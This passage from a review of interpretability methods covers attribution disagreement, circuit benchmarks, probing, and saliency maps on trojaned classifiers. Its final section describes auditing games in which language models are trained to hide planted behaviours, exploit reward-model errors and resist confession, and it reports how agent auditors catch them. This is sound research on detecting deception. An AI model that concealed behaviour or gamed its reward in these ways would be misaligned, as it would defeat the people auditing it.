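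The pattern of disagreement resembles the failing matrix. In a data set on criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second, so agreement depended on how a method computes its scores. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

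Results since then have been mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a single event in a medical recording. The two methods largely agreed on which channels mattered most, but they ranked a few channels very differently. One event is weak evidence, and some agreement was likely because both methods score an input by comparing it with a reference input.

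*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) is a much larger study. It applied five interpretability methods to each of three models that predict where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA, then compared the methods' scores for every position in the DNA sequence. The average rank correlation between two methods never exceeded 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly negative. For the 20 highest-scoring positions, the pair that agreed most had an average Jaccard index of 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20.

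Biologists already know many of the real binding sites, so the study could check the methods against known answers, which auditors usually lack. All five methods located the site reasonably well for one factor whose site is long and distinctive. They almost completely missed the sites of two other factors, which were chosen because the DNA around their sites has an unusual chemical composition. The models may have relied on that composition instead of the site, in which case a map that missed the site could still correctly show what the model used. Either way, an investigator who assumed the highlighted region was the binding site would have been wrong for these two factors with any of the methods. Most investigators would not have tried a second method, since 86% of 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods in genomics used only one.

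### Circuits by method and by task

Researchers have filled in part of a real matrix for circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effects of patching without patching each component separately. They ran the analysis at two scales. The coarse units were whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The fine units were individual neurons within the MLP blocks.

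| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap for the same task, EAP-IG against RelP | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Overlap for different tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near zero for almost every pair |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed instead of another task's (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Median share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |

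The column for whole components has the same fault as the failing matrix. The agreement of 0.23 is better than chance, since two random tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05, but it is less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. The circuits had passed the usual test of necessity, because removing a task's circuit generally hurt that task more than removing random components of the same kinds. But it hurt the task hardly more than removing another task's circuit did.

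In one of the models, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani acknowledge that such reuse may be real, because the same general operations could be useful for many tasks. They also tested whether components found in only one of two circuits were more specific to that circuit's task. Removing the components specific to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing such components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

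The neuron-level circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In the one model where the researchers tried them, circuits made of SAE features behaved much like those made of neurons. So an engineer who disabled Wayfarer's favouritism circuit at the coarse scale might also damage the model's arithmetic, and one who worked with neurons might have a circuit that fits few of the customers' requests.

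Differences between circuits are also easy to overinterpret. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) grouped inputs by frequency and extracted circuits from each group. Circuits from different groups overlapped less than circuits from the same group, but the gap was about as large as the variation from running the search twice on the same data, so it may not mean that the model handles the groups differently. The values in brackets are therefore needed to interpret the rest of the matrix.

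Low agreement between two circuits does not prove that either is wrong. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the language model GPT-2 for a circuit that works out which of two people receives something in a sentence, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, giving a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of those sizes would have scored about 0.02. Each circuit completed all the test sentences correctly with every connection outside it switched off. Méloux and colleagues had already found different circuits that performed equally well in toy networks, and this result extends that finding to a real language model.

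But the Jaccard index gives every connection equal weight, so it can be low even when circuits agree on the few connections that matter most. Chen and colleagues also found three connections that achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing these three from the circuits they had discovered reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. The three were still not strictly necessary, because the researchers found working circuits without them when they treated the task's two sentence patterns separately.

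### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If correct circuits can differ, researchers may learn more from comparing each circuit with the model's behaviour than from comparing circuits with one another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that does this with standard tasks, models and altered prompts. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the altered prompt. The *faithfulness* of a circuit C in a network N is

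f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the network with every component patched or otherwise disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. To avoid depending on one arbitrary size, the benchmark measures circuits Cₖ that keep a proportion k of the connections and computes

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

so a score of 0 is best. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. One version of EAP-IG, the best method overall, scored between 0.00 and 0.22 across the tasks and models. A method that looks for similar activations without intervening on the network ranged from 0.22 to 0.83.

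The benchmark also includes a network that its designers trained to implement a known circuit, to check which connections each method found. Another version of EAP-IG had the highest AUROC, at 0.81. Patching each connection directly, which EAP-IG approximates, had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. But direct patching had the best CMD for GPT-2, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can misjudge their combined effect. Either way, a method can find circuits that reproduce one model's behaviour and still fail to recover the known circuit in another. Chen and colleagues object more generally to rewarding the smallest circuit that works, because this assumes that one compact mechanism is the right answer.

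A follow-up competition provides indirect evidence that methods' errors differ. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods. On a related measure, where higher is better, the entry scored 2.43 for the GPT-2 task, while the version of EAP-IG that did best in the original benchmark scored 1.85. Averaging would not have helped if all four methods made the same errors. However, three of the four are variants of the same technique, and the fourth started from the scores of one of them.

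The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable in the activations, and it includes a discriminant test. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it might first work out the position of the correct option and then retrieve the letter printed there. Researchers take the supposed "position" features from a second question, with a different correct position and different letters, and copy them into the model's run on the original question. The model should then give the original question's letter at the copied position if the features hold the position, or the second question's letter if they hold the letter.

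Copying the entire activation located the two variables in some layers but did poorly on average, because it cannot separate them. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that fit a proposed variable, separated them in many layers and was the best method in the track. SAE features were no better than the individual numbers in the activation. Non-linear methods later made large gains in the competition, but Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear maps can fit an algorithm to an untrained network. The gains would be more convincing if the methods were also tested on a randomised network for comparison.

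### Information that a model holds but does not use

Probes raise a different discriminant problem, because a probe can decode properties that the model does not use. If probes are equally accurate for properties that a model uses and properties that it ignores, an auditor cannot use their accuracy to tell which properties the model uses.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested probes on models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The probes could decode linguistic properties that the models did not need for the task. Much of that information came from the word representations the models started with, not from training on the task. In artificial tasks, probes decoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise in the training data.

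*Amnesic Probing* (2021), by Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg, introduced a more direct test of use. The researchers trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction w that the probe relied on:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Researchers trained a linear probe to read a property from the internal representations of the language model BERT, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could read the property, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracy of the original probes did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

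The removal test is limited because BERT might still hold the property in a non-linear form, and because removing a direction can also remove correlated properties. If Wayfarer's engineers erased "Aldera" and the favouritism disappeared, they would need to check that they hadn't also erased the difference between any two airlines. But the results are enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a property just because a probe can read it.

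### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

The largest application of Campbell and Fiske's ideas to AI is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal. They ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings, which should be similar for benchmarks of the same concept and less similar for benchmarks of different concepts. They excluded eight benchmarks from the main analysis because the models' scores were too close together or the answers had formatting problems.

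Benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed, but often no more than benchmarks for different capabilities did. Reasoning and knowledge, for example, were hard to tell apart. Benchmarks for safety concepts often failed the convergent test as well. Correlations between benchmarks for the same concept, whether bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, were frequently near or below zero. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Their designers meant them to measure different things, and models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other.

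Desai and colleagues also tested for a method effect by predicting the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they defined format only by whether a language model graded the answers, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to about zero (−0.058).

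The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias, and developers often report accuracy on it as their only measure of bias. A question might describe Maria and John going to the gym and ask who is strong, with "not answerable" as the correct choice. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

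The study lacks a full matrix because the benchmarks were not designed to measure every concept in every format. Generally stronger models may also do well on many benchmarks at once, which would raise correlations between different capabilities. Weak agreement about "bias" may mean that the concept has several parts, not that the benchmarks are bad. The effect of grading still matters to auditors, because a language model often judges the output of interpretability tools too. If one model grades both the descriptions of SAE features and the output of an activation oracle, the two may agree partly for that reason.

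### Shared assumptions and different questions

Agreement is weak evidence when two methods would agree whatever the model was doing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the importance of SAE features to a linear probe with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. All three are mathematically identical for a linear probe, because the probe's score is a sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … and each method gives feature i the score wᵢzᵢ (relative to a reference of zero). The researchers used the perfect correlation between the methods only to check their code. An auditor could not treat that correlation as independent confirmation of a finding.

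Different methods can also make the same error, for instance when two circuit searches use the same unrepresentative prompts. Auditors therefore need to know which data, reference inputs and judges the methods share before deciding how much evidence their agreement provides.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many conflicts between saliency methods to different mathematical choices, such as what to compare an input with. When methods differ in this way, asking which one is correct is usually the wrong question. Suppose a simple program scores flights as 5 × discount + 1 × free bags, and one flight has a discount of 0.1 and two free bags. The gradient ranks the discount first (5 against 1), because a small change in the discount would alter the score more than the same change in the number of bags would. Gradient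 × input ranks the bags first (2 against 0.5), because they contribute more to the current score.

Auditors can use this defence only if they specify in advance what each method measures. If an auditor expects a probe to detect whether the airline's name is present and patching to detect whether the model uses it, a high probe score with no effect from patching is informative. If the auditor presented both as measures of favouritism, the same result means the methods failed to converge.

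### The missing matrix

Nobody appears to have published a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for interpretability methods. Li and Subramani come close for circuits, but their main comparisons leave out the overlap between circuits that differ in both task and method. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) published a matrix in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, but it compares metrics for grading explanations. They used it to test whether some metrics measure how well a concept reflects the model's computation (faithfulness) and others measure how easily people can understand it (readability).

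One study scored concepts from a small language model, including SAE features, and discarded four metrics with reliability below 0.9. The remaining faithfulness metrics correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and with readability metrics at between 0 and 0.3, which is roughly the pattern Campbell and Fiske require. Faithfulness metrics that altered the activations in the same way, or measured the change in output in the same way, agreed more than others, so some of their agreement came from shared methods. The coherence of a concept's inputs was nearly unrelated to the coherence of its effects on the output, so the readability metrics measured two different things.

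A matrix for auditing would be harder to build because a saliency map, a probe reading and a circuit have no common unit. Desai and colleagues' approach suggests a solution, which is to correlate scores across many models. Wayfarer's engineers could train 50 versions in which favouritism and advertising language vary independently, then score every version for both properties with a probe, a saliency method and an activation oracle. If the probe's two scores rose and fell together across the versions, while its favouritism score barely correlated with the oracle's, the engineers would have caught the mistake that repeatability tests missed.

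## Planted bugs in image classifiers and what saliency maps revealed

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups planted faults in image classifiers, which are networks that sort photographs or X-rays into categories, to test whether interpretability methods would help people find them. Many of the faults were *spurious cues*, features that accompany a category in the training images but have nothing to do with it, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of one age group. The researchers gave each method's output to people or to a scoring rule used in their place. Most of the methods were saliency methods, which produce a heat map for each image.

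### Backgrounds, wrong labels and a quality test

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights or the images the model receives after training. They planted bugs of each kind and ran 15 saliency methods on them.

To plant a spurious cue, the researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use them. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a more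 lenient comparison, in which the ideal map was weighted by the method's own output for the empty background.

Other bugs showed up less clearly in the saliency maps. When 10% of the training images were deliberately mislabeled, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained with the right labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Some methods also failed the weight-scrambling test described earlier.

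Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, then acted as quality testers at a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. For each question, they saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and maps from one of three saliency methods. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. They firmly rejected a model trained on random labels and a model with a randomised last layer, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

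The predictions were less help with a model that had learned to recognise breeds by the backgrounds of the images. Its median rating was 2 with two of the methods and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, its average rating was slightly higher than that of the model without a bug (3.05 against 2.81). Because no group saw only the predictions, the study can't show whether the maps improved anyone's judgement.

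### Cues that the user does not suspect

The backgrounds were visible in those photographs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know which cue to look for and may have no image that contains it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its answer to the associated category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

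If the user knows about the tag and runs a saliency method on an X-ray that contains it, the map highlights the tag fairly well. For the hand X-rays, maps from the faulty network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map of the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21.

But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On hand X-rays, the sound network's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the same ideal map. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs to see the map from a sound network before drawing any conclusion.

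To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on images without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the bug, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. For three of the four saliency methods, the maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. The difference would help only a user who knew what a sound network's map should look like.

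*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), found a further problem with this measure. Artificial heat maps designed to be ideal scored 0.991 and maps of random noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one.

The 2022 user study is stronger evidence. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps from the saliency method SmoothGrad, a list of the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a category is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user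 defines with examples. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the SmoothGrad maps lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, and left the sound model's median at 4. So the maps made people doubt the faulty model more, but not enough to reject it. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, which looks more like general caution than detection of the fault.

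TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. A variant instead cuts images into segments and tests those as concepts, but it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Trojans and synthetic images

A *trojan*, also called a backdoor, is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley meant to make the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork meant to produce the label "cicada". The patches worked on 92 to 98% of test images, and the objects on only 31 to 43%.

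In a generous test, the researchers ran 16 saliency methods on 100 images with a patch in view and correlated each map with the patch's true position. Most methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations* (later updated), interpreted this result less harshly, saying that most methods found the patch approximately. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to confirm a suspicion, but the edge detector would have been just as useful.

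*Feature synthesis* starts from an output, such as "cicada", and generates images that produce it, so the auditor doesn't need a photograph with the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own on 1,000 people. Each person saw images from one method, or from all nine, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single methods, people chose correctly less than half the time, and none of the methods worked for the styles. People did best when they saw images from all nine methods, but the margin was not statistically significant.

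The researchers conclude that synthesis methods outperform saliency maps despite having less information. However, the comparison is uneven because they scored saliency maps by pixel correlation and synthetic images by people's answers. The synthesis tests also relied on information that an auditor would lack. The images were generated for the category that the trojan produced, and participants chose from a list that included the right trigger. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to consider all 1,000 categories and describe the trigger without a list.

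### Flagging an anomalous model

Denain and Steinhardt came closer to an open search. They asked whether a method's output looks unusual for a faulty model, even if nobody can say what is wrong. They took 24 anomalous models and 12 reference models that differed only in their random seeds. For each image they computed

A = (average distance from the suspect model's visualisation to the reference ones) / (average distance between the reference ones)

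The distance came from a measure of visual similarity that agrees fairly well with human judgement. A method counted as detecting a model if the model's average A over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every reference model's.

Ten of the models had unusual training that usually lowered their accuracy. Each method detected at least nine of these, but an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed most of them too. The other 14 models had subtler faults, and the table shows how many of them each method detected. The first four methods are saliency methods. *Caricatures* are synthetic images that show what a layer responds to in a photograph.

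| Fault | Models | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No training images for one category | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second test, the researchers mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the model behaved abnormally, and checked whether A was higher for the abnormal ones. For trojans, integrated gradients separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. But with only ordinary photographs, it had detected the trojan in just one of the same six models.

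The saliency maps changed a lot when the trigger was in the picture, but usually not enough to reveal the bug when the trigger was absent. This is the clearest evidence that confirming a bug differs from discovering one, because the networks and the method were the same in both cases and no human judgement was involved. Similarly, an auditor who suspects that Wayfarer favours Aldera can write prompts that mention the airline. An auditor without that suspicion might run a saliency method on a hundred questions about baggage and see nothing unusual.

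Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so failures are more informative than successes. Half of the trojans came from altering 30 to 50% of the training images, far more than a stealthy attacker would alter. The tests also relied on a dozen bug-free versions of the model, which auditors rarely have.

### Later studies

A follow-up contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), added four trojans with secret triggers. Entrants guessed the triggers without the list of options that had made the original survey easier.

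Two studies suggest ways around the limits of saliency maps. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to rely on a red patch misclassified a sheep as a cow. The photograph contained no patch, so the Grad-CAM map could not show one. The researchers traced the error to an influential training image and found that the patch in that image drove the prediction. *DeCoDEx* (2024) used chest X-rays with a black dot planted mostly in images of patients with fluid around the lungs. A standard method for generating *counterfactual images*, which are images edited to change the classifier's answer, mainly altered the dot. The researchers wanted edits that showed the disease, so they corrected this, but an auditor would have learned about the dot from these edits.

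In other recent work, the judge is told what to look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warned participants about spurious correlations, giving the example of a wolf detector that relies on snow, and then asked them to mark suspicious concepts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied an SAE to a collapsed-lung classifier trained on data in which every positive case showed a chest drain. The instructions for judging the SAE's features mentioned the drain. Both designs test whether a judge can recognise a kind of fault that somebody has already described.

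In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether saliency maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. None of the models had a planted bug, so the ratings can't show whether the students' trust was justified.

### Users, displays or methods?

Defenders of saliency maps can blame these failures on inexperienced users, poor displays or badly chosen methods. Users can't be the whole explanation, because saliency methods also did badly in the two studies that replaced people with a scoring rule. But there is good evidence that people miss information the maps contain.

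Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each of three cues, using simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell whether a heat map came from a faulty network, and tested it on networks it had not seen. It was right 72 to 83% of the time for flat shapes and 99 to 100% for three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even when the images lacked the cue and came from categories the cue did not affect, although people would probably see nothing wrong with those maps.

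The classifier learned from labelled examples of networks that relied on the same cue, so this result does not show that auditors could discover an unknown cue. A classifier trained on networks that rely on a stripe might not recognise a network that relies on a hospital tag.

Integrated gradients detected every model with a spurious cue but only one with a trojan, while caricatures did almost the reverse. An auditor who used only one of these methods could miss a fault that the other would have caught. Changing the measure of visual similarity used for scoring also reduced the number of trojaned models that guided backpropagation detected from four to one. No method in the main comparison exposed the missing category or the blurred faces.

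Much less is known about the effect of how saliency maps are displayed. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, warn that comparisons of saliency methods also depend on how researchers process the maps afterwards and which of the model's outputs they explain. The two user studies by Adebayo and colleagues varied the model and the type of explanation, but not how the maps were drawn. The 2022 study can separate the effects of explanations, predictions and warnings from one another. To test the effect of the display, researchers would have to show different groups the same map drawn in different ways.

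## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Most of the image studies showed people a fixed set of pictures and asked for a verdict. An auditor of a language model can also question the model, but the model may deny the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Researchers reproduce this situation in an *auditing game*. A red team plants a behaviour in a model and usually trains the model to hide it, and a blue team tries to find it.

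Researchers measure a tool's uplift by comparing games in which the blue team has the tool with games in which it doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures uplift the same way, but warns that it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### From human teams to agents

In the first blind game, four human teams investigated the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose odd behaviours all came from one hidden motivation. Three teams detected that motivation, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

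Human teams cannot usefully audit the same model twice, because after the first attempt they know the planted behaviour. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful comparison of tools. In 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with agents, which are language models that call tools and choose their own next steps. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same point, give half of them a tool and compare the two groups' average results.

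Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it solved the original game in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be optimistic, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

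Another of the company's agents wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, the finished test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held many conversations to look for anything worrying and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

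Anthropic notes that agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that doesn't help an agent might therefore still help a human auditor.

### The original game without the training data

In the original game, the hidden motivation was to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. The red team had trained the target on invented documents about a study that listed 52 such errors, then taught it to exploit 47 of them. Anthropic's 2025 agents could win using an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed using an SAE trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

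Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a new agent. They trained an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) on general text only. An agent won if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors. Agents with the NLA could win without access to the target's training data. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found that the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any configuration. It yielded features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motivation behind them.

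The researchers made two choices that favoured the autoencoder. They applied both tools to a layer where earlier work on this target had found the relevant feature. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This change was reasonable, since the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it makes the win rates harder to compare with earlier ones.

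The uplift also depended on the agent's other tools. When agents' searches were limited to the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well by searching, and the autoencoder added nothing.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single target cannot show which ones work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 targets by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training models not to confess. All the targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

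The researchers planted each behaviour in one of these ways:

- **Transcripts.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

They then used an automated system to extract confessions and trained the models to resist it. With *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they trained on these conversations after another model had rewritten the replies to remove the confessions. With *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary that document-trained models at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

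The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. It investigated each target 16 times per configuration. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

Several of the tools were black-box. *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its reply with chosen words. *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and gave the agent all the results. The agent could also read conversations between the target and Petri, an automated system.

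| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

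| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Success stays at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Success falls by 3.8 points |

White-box tools helped on only one type of target, and scaffolded text completion did much better on that type, at 86.6%. Activation oracles and steering with a vector computed from prefilled confessions were the strongest white-box tools. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

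The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on the type of target. It succeeded in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models with KTO. There were equal numbers of document-trained and transcript-trained targets, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. Continuing raw text resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, which may be why the tool works better on them. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Nobody knows which type of target most resembles a commercial model with a real problem.

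In some cases, a tool made a large difference. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On the document-trained SFT version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to the subject of regulation. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion raised it to 15. Another target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped expose this behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the target wrote messages as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

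Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suggest why white-box tools did worse after KTO. They applied natural-language autoencoders to document-trained models and found that the descriptions mentioned the planted behaviour much less often for the KTO versions than for the SFT versions. Their preferred explanation is that KTO left the models with less information about their own behaviour, but they can't rule out that the models learned to conceal it more thoroughly. If the preferred explanation is right, a tool that looks for a model's knowledge of its own habits will miss habits that the model doesn't represent. Wayfarer, for example, could favour Aldera without any activation representing that it does.

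Planting a behaviour can also introduce accidental ones. In the first release of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, KTO models sometimes added an invented user message to their own replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they scanned, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. The success rates above come from the repeated experiments.

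### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They ran the tool on fixed prompts and asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the tool's output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a discrepancy they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for it.

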